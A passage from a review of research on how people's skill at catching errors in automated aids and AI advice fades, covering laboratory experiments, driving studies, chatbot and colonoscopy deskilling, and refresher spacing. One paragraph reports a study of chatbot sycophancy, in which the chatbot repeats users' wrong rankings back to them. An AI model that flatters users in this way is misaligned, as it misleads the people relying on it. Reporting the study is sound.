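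An armed force could copy this by telling all its officers about every error anyone finds in the aid. An officer who learns only from personal experience may get a usable lesson once in ten weeks, but twenty officers who share the errors they find would hear of about two a week. Reading about a colleague's bad route is probably weaker practice than catching one, but it would remind officers of the aid's typical mistakes.

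### AI-generated faces

Telling AI-generated faces from photographs of real people is another sorting task in which the bad items imitate the good ones. The four DISCERN-AI experiments (2026), with 661 participants, found that training for this task still worked in a surprise test 20 days later.

Twenty days is too short to show whether this skill lasts longer than phishing detection. If people lost half their gain every four months at a steady proportional rate, they would still have about 89% of it after 20 days. Over a longer follow-up, newer image generators may no longer produce the flaws people learned to look for, so researchers would need to test people on both old and new faces to separate forgetting from outdated knowledge.

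## Experiments and road studies with imperfect automated aids

The logistics officer's bad routes, unlike phishing emails, come from a source that is nearly always right. Psychologists have recreated that situation by giving people an automated aid that works well for a while and then fails. Some also tested whether experiencing failures during training protects people later. Most of these experiments lasted only hours or days, and the longest records come from drivers using adaptive cruise control.

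### Training with an aid that fails

A research group in Berlin ran several such experiments with engineering students, using a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an alarm went off and the aid gave a diagnosis. The student could accept it at once or first check it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and other readings. The software logged every click, so the researchers could count how many of the necessary readings each student opened.

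In one of these experiments, published in 2008, the researchers warned 24 people that the aid might fail but let only some of them see it give false diagnoses during training. In the test phase, those who had seen failures checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning. It is unclear whether they were also less likely to follow wrong advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants, about five people, accepted a wrong diagnosis. If the two groups were the same size, even a split of four to one could easily have come from chance.

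Manzey and colleagues' experiment with 88 students gives a first hint of how long the protection lasts. The students had learned to diagnose faults by hand on earlier days, and on the test day the researchers warned them to check every diagnosis. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Each student then received either 5 correct diagnoses over about half an hour or 20 over about two hours, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many of the 22 students in each group accepted that last diagnosis.

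| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses (30 minutes) | After 20 correct diagnoses (2 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 (27%) | 3 (14%) |
| One failure at the start | 0 (0%) | 2 (9%) |

Across the half-hour and two-hour groups, 5% of the students who had met an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 20% of the others. Nearly all of that difference comes from the half-hour groups. In the two-hour groups, two students who had met an early failure accepted it, compared with three of the others, so the protection may already have been wearing off. The groups are too small to be sure, and the students' clicks suggest that it wasn't. In the two-hour groups, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the others opened 92.0%, with no sign that the gap had narrowed.

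An early failure sharply lowered the students' trust ratings, which recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking stayed high throughout. A trainer who relied on a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the lesson had worn off. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes the same design, number of students and results, so the two papers almost certainly report one experiment.

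People who see an aid fail seem to learn to watch only for that kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained students with an aid that either worked perfectly or raised no alarm for two faults out of ten, then tested them over the next 100 minutes of the same session. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had trained with the perfect aid and only heard a warning failed to notice, against 18% of those who had met missed faults in training. By the second miss, the warned group had also met one, and the two groups did about equally well. When the aid then gave a false diagnosis, 74% of the students accepted it, in similar proportions in both groups, so practice with missed alarms had not made them more suspicious of diagnoses.

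The longest delay between training and test in these laboratory experiments was one week. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a similar task. Depending on the group, their aid made no errors, sometimes named the wrong cause or sometimes missed faults. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, so their lack of practice with wrong diagnoses still mattered after a week. Because everyone took the test after the same delay, the results can't show how much anyone had forgotten.

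If officers learn as narrowly as these students did, a course that shows the aid relying on old bridge reports may do little to help them catch errors in road times. The course would need examples of each known type of error.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, is more pessimistic. It states that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following an aid's wrong advice. Two years later, Manzey and colleagues suggested that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure. The two statements are compatible if "prevent" means "prevent in every case", since two of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure still accepted the last wrong diagnosis.

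### Opening the evidence and missing what it says

People can follow wrong advice without having forgotten anything or skipped a check. In another experiment in the 2012 paper, 42 students each worked with one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without one. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave its first wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) accepted it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

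The students with an aid had learned the same material as the others the day before. When they went back to working by hand in the final part of the session, they diagnosed about as many faults correctly as they had before using the aid, so they still had the knowledge to catch the error.

Eleven of the 18 students had also opened every reading they needed, and each of those readings clearly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error slowed down at the contradictory readings, while those who missed it spent no longer on them than on readings that agreed with the aid.

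In the 88-student experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation after the last diagnosis and asked students what they had seen. Six of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the flow had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

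A retention test for the officer should therefore record more than whether the officer opened the bridge report, because an officer who opens every report out of habit and takes nothing in would look careful in the log. Recording the time spent on each report would help, as would occasionally asking the officer for the date of the report they just closed.

The Berlin experiments also give some idea of which checks people drop. Over the session, students opened fewer of the useful but inessential readings but kept opening about 93% of the essential ones. They completed 98% of the necessary checks for simple faults and 91% for the most complex ones, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch the effect. Students were especially likely to skip those interventions when they used the most automated version of the aid, which carried out the whole repair after one confirmation.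 The officer might similarly keep glancing at the date of the bridge report long after they stop comparing road times with the weather forecast.

### Practising a good routine beside a machine-learning aid

Another way to teach checking is to require it for a while. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), participants collected evidence about the movements of ships. According to *Research Projects*, a web page about this line of work, a machine-learning aid used the evidence to predict which ship was hostile. At first, participants had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid heavily. Later they could choose how much evidence to gather and when to use the aid.

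The behaviour only partly persisted once it was no longer required. When people could choose, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less often than they had during the compulsory practice. They still performed better than on trials without the aid, and Patton and colleagues see short periods of required good practice as a promising form of training. But a comparison with unaided trials can't separate the benefit of the practice from the benefit of having an aid.

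The experiment measured what people did once they were free to choose, not what they remembered after a long break. If officers behave the same way, they would check more often while a prompt makes them enter the date of the bridge report, and lose some of that gain once the prompt is gone. Observers could easily mistake that drop for skill decay, even though the officers would still know what to check.

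### Cruise-control limits that drivers never meet

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to hold a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver has to step in when they fail. Like the officer, the driver supervises a system that usually works. Researchers have followed such drivers for weeks or months.

Matthias Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes two such studies. In the first, 51 people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, all using the same system. Before the first drive, each person read one of three descriptions of it. One was correct, one left out the problems that would occur, and one added problems that never occurred.

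The three groups' understanding of the system converged towards the correct description as they drove. Those who had read about problems that never occurred gradually stopped believing in them. Participants did a visual side task throughout each drive, and drivers who expected trouble paused it as a risky situation approached. The people who had read about the invented problems were already less alert to them on the second drive.

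Drivers who had not heard about the real problems became alert to them only after encountering them, and then paused the side task in similar situations on later drives. Their trust in the system fell steadily over the six weeks. Trust grew steadily among drivers who had received the correct description, even though they encountered the same problems. Armed forces therefore have little reason to hide an aid's weaknesses to win users' trust.

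The problems that dropped out of drivers' understanding in the simulator study were false, so losing them made that understanding more accurate. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) studied real limits in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*. Fifteen drivers read the owner's manual and then drove a car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) ten times along the same route over two months. Learning, trust and acceptance rose quickly, levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel, and did not decline afterwards. But drivers tended to forget limits that they had read about and never met. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding users of such limits periodically.

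For someone planning refreshers, this is probably the most relevant result in the driving research. The drivers had proper instruction, used the system regularly and got better at using it, yet over the same two months their knowledge of some of its weaknesses faded. Regular use did not prevent this. The study covered only 15 people on one route, and it had no comparison group that read the manual and then did not drive, so we can't tell whether use made the knowledge fade faster.

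### Six months with a new car

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, followed 39 people in the United States who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The 37 who completed the study answered the same 23 questions six times over about six months. Eight questions were about what the system does and 15 about its limits. Participants also rated their confidence in their answers on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to a percentage.

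| Week | Correct on functions | Correct on limits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

From the start, the owners knew what the system did. Their knowledge of its limits improved by about eight percentage points, nearly all of it in the first month, but the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Some of it may have come from answering the same questions six times. At six months, owners were more confident than at one month but did not know noticeably more. This is another reason not to let officers decide for themselves when they need a refresher.

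Carney and colleagues also sorted the owners into four groups by their final scores and confidence. The 19 owners in the two low-scoring groups scored lower at the end, on average, than at the start. Twelve of them were confident in their answers, and their confidence had risen by 18.5 points while their scores fell by 3.6. These falls are weak evidence that anyone lost knowledge, because sorting people by their final score will always put those who happened to do badly that day in the low groups.

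These owners had learned mostly from experience. The researchers compared them with drivers from an earlier experiment, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (2020). Half of its 78 drivers had received detailed information about the system's functions and limits, and they scored 93% on the knowledge test. The other half had received only basic instructions and scored 66%. Carney and colleagues' drivers averaged 75% after six months of ownership, so a short, detailed briefing had apparently taught drivers more than six months on the road had.

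Twenty-seven of the owners later drove in a simulator where the cruise control failed to react to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a car half out of its lane. The briefed drivers reacted faster than the owners to the motorcycle, but the two groups did not differ significantly on the other two hazards. Across all three sets of drivers, those who knew more reacted sooner to each hazard.

The comparison overstates the briefing's effect, though. The researchers used a screening questionnaire to choose the well-informed group, so some of those drivers probably knew more to begin with. They also took the test soon after the briefing, and nobody tested them again six months later. A retest then would have provided the closest thing in this literature to a half-loss time for knowledge of an aid's limits.

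### What daily use maintains

All of these results fit the simple explanation that people retain the knowledge they use. Cruise-control owners use the system's functions on every drive, and their knowledge of those functions stays near the maximum. People use their knowledge of a failure only when that failure happens, which is rare with a good aid.

In the Berlin experiment with three versions of the aid, two versions left students to stabilise the spacecraft's systems by hand during a repair, and these students got better at it over the session. The most automated version did the stabilising itself, and students who used it got slightly worse at doing it by hand. All three groups kept checking diagnoses, and none got worse at diagnosing faults. The effect on manual control was weak and appeared over hours. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects usually take months or years to develop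 outside the laboratory, so their experiments may understate them.

The account also predicts that people should learn from failures when they do happen, and the evidence supports this. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (2023) describes an experiment in which 16 drivers new to adaptive cruise control completed four simulator sessions about a week apart. Some met only routine difficulties, such as slow traffic ahead, while others also met rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. After one session, the drivers who had met rare difficulties understood the system as well as the other group did after four. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were so few drivers. The rare events also occurred in every session, so the experiment did not test how long the knowledge lasts once they stop.

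Drivers who are warned about a limit they never encounter might forget the warning, or they might remember it and come to doubt it, as the simulator drivers had good reason to do with the invented problems. Such doubt can be reasonable, depending on how rare the failure is. Suppose the officer is 90% sure that the aid sometimes relies on old bridge reports, and would notice if it did. If the warning is true and such errors occur in 1 recommendation in 200, then 12 weeks and 480 recommendations without one should lower that confidence to about 45%. If they occur in 1 in 2,000, the same 12 weeks should lower it only to about 88%, because an error that rare would probably not have turned up yet.

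A sensible officer would therefore keep believing warnings about the rarest errors longest. Drivers may not reason this way, and none of the driving studies distinguished forgetting a warning from doubting it. The difference matters for a refresher, because a reminder is enough for an officer who has forgotten the warning, but one who has stopped believing it needs evidence, such as a recent case in which the aid made that mistake.

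Two officers with the same aid will also lose the ability to spot different types of error, because they encounter different ones by chance. One may have caught three old bridge reports since the course and never seen a wrong road time, while a colleague has had the opposite experience. If officers log the errors they find, trainers can look up which types each officer has not met for months and build that officer's refresher around them. None of these studies tried this, but it follows from their most consistent finding, and it would spare officers from rehearsing errors they already practise spotting in their daily work.

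## Studies of people advised by current AI systems

The spacecraft simulator and the cruise controls in the older experiments were fairly simple automation. Studies of people advised by chatbots and other AI models are newer, and few of them test people after a delay. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that researchers have mostly used single sessions to test techniques for making people think about AI advice, such as asking for the user's own answer before showing the AI's. Researchers have followed some users for longer, including logistics experts working with an AI planning system, but de Jong points out that these studies measured trust and reliance, not whether people could still reason independently.

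### Training people to question a chatbot

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested 76 French middle-school pupils two days after a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. In the workshop, the pupils also practised judging a chatbot's answers and improving their requests to it. For the test, they and 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested request to type in. Half of these requests left out information the chatbot needed, which usually led to a poor answer, and nobody told the pupils about this.

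| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a poor request | 48.5% | 33.3% |
| Rejected a good request | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor request | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Sensitivity to poor requests (d′) | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils rejected significantly more poor requests, but the difference in d′ could easily be chance (p = 0.15). They may mostly have become more willing to reject whatever the screen suggested. Clerc and colleagues found no difference in response bias, but their measure, β, depends on sensitivity as well as the threshold for rejecting. The criterion c, calculated from the group rates in the table, is 0.35 for the workshop pupils and 0.62 for the others, so the workshop pupils seem to have needed less doubt before rejecting a request.

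More encouragingly, pupils who had attended the workshop asked follow-up questions about twice as often after a poor request, and they were better at judging whether an answer was correct. But the school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test. Clerc and colleagues also cite a 2025 school study by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI-literacy course did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

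Another training experiment, *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. Sixty adults ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed each ranking with a chatbot, and then gave a final ranking. They did two scenarios before watching training videos and two immediately afterwards. The videos taught 32 of them ways to avoid sycophantic answers, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the request and asking for criticism. The other 28 learned general tips on writing clear requests.

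The sycophancy training did not make people's final rankings more accurate, and the chatbot repeated users' wrong choices about as often as before. However, it became less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the position the user had given it. Some of this improvement may be a return to the average, because on one measure the chatbot had agreed with this group unusually closely before the training.

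The experiment still shows a risk for the logistics officer if the aid accepts typed questions, because people who began with worse rankings got worse advice. An officer who tells the aid which route looks best before asking for advice may get back their own mistake, and would have no independent answer to compare it with.

### A month of AI help with judging news

An officer can overrule a plausible route only if they know enough about routes to see what is wrong with it. Several studies have therefore measured how people's own skill changes while they use AI, usually by testing them without it.

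*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and straight afterwards judged new items alone. The discussions raised accuracy on the items discussed by about 21 percentage points. Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

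That decline is the paper's headline result, but people's accuracy at the start of each session is better evidence about lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since they last used the chatbot. This starting accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the true change could be anything from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall in accuracy at the end of sessions came partly from fatigue or short-term dependence on the chatbot.

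Nearly all of the end-of-session decline was in spotting fakes. The fitted trend implies a loss of about 26 points on fake items over the four weeks and 3 points on real ones. If people had only become more trusting, their accuracy on real items should have risen, because they would have accepted more of them. It did not, so they probably lost some ability to tell real from fake, unless their accuracy on real items was already too high to rise much.

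The experiment had no group that judged news for a month without a chatbot, so boredom or harder items could explain some of the decline. Each score is based on only about four items per person. The researchers removed every item that the chatbot misjudged in advance testing, so participants had little or no reason to overrule it. The result is relevant because the officer's aid is right nearly as often as the chatbot was, but the study did not test whether people could catch the chatbot's mistakes.

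### Giving up sooner without the AI

Three randomised experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) give clearer evidence of cause and effect, but over a much shorter time. The researchers gave some participants a chatbot that already had the solution to each problem, then removed it without warning after 5 to 12 problems. Everyone then tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

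| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI help / never had AI | Skipped: after AI help / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but the chatbot could help weak participants solve enough to stay in. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken before any AI help, and the gap shrank to 6 points. The difference in skipping was no longer significant in the second experiment, though it was in the reading experiment.

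Skipping matters for the officer because checking a route takes effort. Someone used to instant answers may open the bridge report, find it hard to interpret, and accept the recommendation anyway. But these sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterward, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, summarises a much longer study, a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. Nobody assigned the students to use AI, so the estimated effect of AI depends on assumptions about how they would have scored without it.

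### Endoscopists before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel looking for growths, and an AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the data cover 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced endoscopists in the three months before and after the change. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

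A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find such a decline. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that endoscopists found such polyps less often after using AI.

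| Endoscopists | Unaided, before AI | Unaided, after AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists appeared to improve mostly because three of those with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The odds ratio, which accounts for differences between endoscopists, shows almost no change.

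Neither study randomly assigned anyone to use AI. In Poland, the patients examined without AI may have differed before and after AI was introduced, and detection may vary with the season. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall in detection. The Norwegian trial could have missed a short-lived loss of skill. Most of its endoscopists did dozens of unaided examinations in the last phase, and some did more than 200, so they could have regained any lost skill before the measurements ended.

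A third study had a similar result to the Norwegian one. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes research by Okumura and colleagues that covered three years and more than 4,700 examinations at one centre. Unaided detection did not decline after the centre introduced AI. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. The research team included developers of the AI system, which is a reason for some caution.

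Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a large, general loss of unaided skill is unlikely, though a loss at some centres remains possible. The doctors also kept using the skill, because they still had to watch the whole examination with the AI switched on. By contrast, an officer who receives finished routes may stop planning routes altogether.

### Practice with AI that improved unaided skill

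In two experiments, working with AI made people better at doing the task without it. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical trainees to tell cancerous from harmless growths on lung scans. None of the trainees had experience reading scans. In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. Half saw the AI's analysis of each case, which outlined the growth, listed its measured features and estimated the probability of cancer. Everyone then diagnosed 30 new scans, some with the AI and some without.

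Among those who diagnosed the scans alone, accuracy was 0.710 after the workshop with AI and 0.678 after the workshop without it. This gain of about one more correct diagnosis in 30 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.034).

The experiment also measured override discrimination, because the AI was wrong about 5 of the 30 scans. Among trainees who had the AI while diagnosing, the two workshops led to these rates:

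| Workshop | Overruled wrong advice (H) | Overruled right advice (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 66.7% | 22.8% | 1.18 | 0.16 |
| With AI | 65.5% | 15.5% | 1.41 | 0.31 |

The d′ and c values come from the group rates. Trainees who had learned with the AI caught about as many of its errors as those who had not, and overruled fewer of its right answers, so they were better at discriminating between the two.

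He and colleagues also report that these trainees rejected wrong advice more often, 81.2% of the time compared with 70.5%, but that result depends on an odd definition of wrong advice. They counted the AI as diagnosing cancer only when its estimated probability of cancer exceeded 95%. A trainee who saw an estimate of 80% and correctly answered "cancer" would therefore count as having rejected wrong advice. The AI was wrong about 13 scans under this definition, but at least 8 of those diagnoses were correct by the ordinary 50% cut-off.

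In the second experiment, using the AI on the job brought a larger benefit. Trainees who had its help with only the first 15 scans got 87.7% of the last 15 right, compared with 77.8% for those who never had it. He and colleagues report no test after a longer delay, so the trainees may have lost some or all of these gains within weeks.

### Why AI use helps in some cases and harms in others

People who leave more of the work to the AI seem to do worse later without it. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the participants with a chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for those who never had a chatbot. The three groups had done about equally well on the test before any AI help.

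*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants put six objects in order and could accept a small penalty to have an AI reveal some of the positions. Those who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 objects correctly on average without it, compared with 4.99 for people of similar initial ability who had not used the AI. They also took about 50% longer. Lighter users did at least as well as the non-users they were matched with. In both experiments participants chose how to use the AI, so the heavy users may have been people who would have learned less anyway.

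Asking for full answers cannot be the whole explanation, because the lung-scan AI gave a full answer every time and people still learned. In that study, the scan stayed on the screen beside the AI's estimate, and trainees still had to make a diagnosis. They had been warned that the AI had flaws, and the best performers won a prize, so copying the AI was a poor strategy. In the fractions experiments, the chatbot was accurate, pay did not depend on the score, and participants could get the solution by typing "answer?".

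The comparison groups differed too. People who did fractions without a chatbot got useful practice and saw the correct solution after each mistake, so people whose chatbot did the work mainly lost practice. Beginners looking at lung scans alone often do not know which features matter, so an AI that points at the growth gives them something to learn from. An officer who has already learned to plan routes is more like the fractions group, with more to lose than the beginners from not practising and less to gain from seeing examples.

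A natural remedy is to make people examine the evidence and commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but the only delayed test of this found no benefit. In that test, reported by Trattner, 552 US adults practised checking ten health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict first, one had to look at evidence and give a judgment before seeing it, and one practised with sources and no AI. After a median of eight days, 474 participants judged 16 new claims without the AI. The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group and possibly a little worse (odds ratio 0.79, p = 0.052). The groups differed in how much feedback they got and whether they could revise their answers, so the result does not rule out a benefit from judging first.

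The safest conclusion for the officer is that an aid should show the bridge report and the weather forecast beside the route, and that the officer should keep planning some routes by hand. Hand planning would at least preserve the knowledge needed to recognise a bad route, but none of these experiments tested whether it would also keep the officer checking the aid's routes.

### A protocol with a delayed test

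Trattner also proposes a standard test of what people retain after using AI to check claims. Researchers test everyone without AI, then randomly assign them to one of four activities: practice with an AI that gives its verdict first, practice with an AI that shows evidence first, practice without AI, or an unrelated task of the same length. After 7 to 14 days, everyone judges new claims without AI. The claims must be new because people might remember the answers to old ones.

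Two numbers summarise the results:

transfer effect = delayed accuracy after AI practice − delayed accuracy after the comparison activity

tool-removal cost = accuracy now with the AI − accuracy now without it

In Trattner's made-up example, people score 70% on the delayed test after practice with AI, 70% after practice without AI and 60% after an unrelated task. The transfer effect is therefore 0 points compared with practice without AI and 10 points compared with the unrelated task, so whether practice with AI appears to help depends on the comparison. If the AI also raises accuracy by 20 points while people use it, Trattner calls this "verification on loan" relative to practice without AI, because the extra accuracy lasts only as long as people have the tool.

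Measuring the tool-removal cost requires an early test that randomizes whether the AI is available for each new claim. Trattner's experiment instead gave participants the AI for the first four claims and withheld it for the last four. Accuracy in the answer-first group fell from 88.6% to 69.2%, but part of that drop could be due to tiredness rather than the loss of the AI.

The early test is also practice, so it could change the scores a week later. Under the protocol, researchers can randomly excuse some people in every group from the early test. Comparing the excused people's delayed scores across groups shows the effect of the original practice alone. Their scores can also be compared with everyone else's to show how much people learned from the early test.

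### Measuring override discrimination over months

Trattner's delayed test takes the AI away, so it measures only whether people can judge claims unaided, which is one part of the officer's skill. A study of override discrimination would need a second delayed test in which the aid is present and makes some right and some wrong recommendations, with no feedback. Trattner also points out that practice with an assistant that is always correct cannot show whether people rely appropriately on one that makes mistakes. Giving both tests would help to explain any decline. An officer who still plans routes well but no longer catches the aid's errors has probably lost knowledge of its weaknesses or the habit of checking. One who does badly on both tests may need to practise route planning.

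The study would also have to assign officers at random to reliance training or to an ordinary course on operating the aid. Without that comparison, the researchers could not measure the gain from reliance training or track its loss. Different officers should take the test at each delay, for example after one, three, six and twelve months, as in the study of the German surveying office. The researchers should rotate the sets of recommendations among these groups, because otherwise a harder set at six months could look like forgetting.

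Officers' work between the course and the test matters as much as the length of the gap. If some use the aid every day and others work without it, comparing them shows how months of mostly good advice affect the skill, apart from the passage of time. Random assignment would be best, but an armed force may only be able to compare officers who keep using the aid with those who happen to rotate into other jobs. For those who keep using it, researchers would need a log of the errors each officer encountered and found out about. If the aid has changed since the course, they should test officers on saved recommendations from the old version as well as on current ones.

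Such a study would be large but feasible. Suppose each officer judges 20 wrong and 20 right recommendations, and officers' true d′ varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. Researchers would need about 36 officers at each test date to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.12 to 1.64, half of the training gain in the earlier example. Testing right after the course and on four later dates would require 180 trained officers, or 225 to allow for a fifth dropping out, plus the comparison groups. Detecting a loss of a quarter of the gain would require about 140 officers per date.

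The researchers could also plant a few errors in live work, as long as someone withdraws every route that contains one before a convoy sets out on it.

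## Experiments and models on spacing refresher training

When to retrain depends on more than how fast a skill fades, because the timing of a refresher also affects how fast the skill fades afterwards. People remember material longer when they study it in separate sessions than when they spend the same time on it in one sitting. This spacing effect is among the best-documented findings in psychology. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, pooled 317 experiments on it, nearly all of them short. Only about a dozen of the reports they examined had tested people a day or more after the last session.

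A review does little good if it comes too soon, when people still know the material, or too late, when they have forgotten most of it and have to learn it again. The best gap is between these extremes, and it is longer when the memory has to last longer. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that people tie a memory to the circumstances in which they formed it. Circumstances change more over a year than over a week, so when a test is far off, widely separated study sessions make it more likely that the circumstances of at least one will resemble those of the test.

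### The best gap for remembering a fact

The largest long-term test of this idea is Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), *Spacing Effects in Learning*. They taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts over the internet, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). In the first session, people answered questions until they got each fact right once. After a gap of three minutes to 105 days, they went through all the questions twice more and saw the correct answers. The final test came 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after that review. Each person was in one of 26 combinations of gap and test delay, and everyone got the same amount of review.

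| Delay from review to final test | Best gap before the review | Gap as a share of the delay | Extra recall compared with an immediate review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

The researchers estimated the best gaps by fitting smooth curves to the results, while the last column uses the best gap they tested. On a multiple-choice test, which is easier than recall, the best gaps were slightly shorter, with a best gap of 25 days for the longest delay. The groups tested after 350 days had only 25 to 45 people each, so "about a month" is as precise as the data allow.

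In an earlier laboratory study by the same group, 150 people took a final test six months after their review. Those who had reviewed after one month did best. Those who had reviewed sooner did much worse, while those who had reviewed later, after up to six months, did only slightly worse. A trainer who is unsure of the best date should therefore choose a later one, at least if only the final test matters.

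The logistics officer may encounter a bad route in any week, whereas participants in the experiment only had to remember the facts on the final test, even if they forgot them all between the two sessions. The experiment therefore shows when to hold a single refresher so that its effects last, but not how often to retrain someone whose judgment must never fall below a certain level.

The material also differs, since the participants saw the same 32 questions each time, each with a one-word answer. The officer may well forget and relearn a fact such as "the aid treats old bridge reports as new" in much the same way. But noticing that a route the officer has never seen relies on an old report takes more than recalling that fact. The officer's threshold for overruling the aid is not this kind of memory, and months of good advice can keep raising it however well the trainers time the refresher.

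### Trials of resuscitation practice

Most hospital staff seldom have to revive anyone but must be able to do it at once, a problem similar to the one armed forces face. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is mostly a physical skill, but it is one of the few skills for which researchers have randomly assigned people to different refresher intervals and followed them for a year.

Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, assigned 167 nurses to practise every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. At each session, the nurses did two minutes of CPR on a manikin with feedback and coaching. They had up to three attempts to reach an "excellent" standard, defined as at least 90% of compressions with the correct depth, rate and full chest release.

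| Practice interval | Excellent CPR at 12 months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
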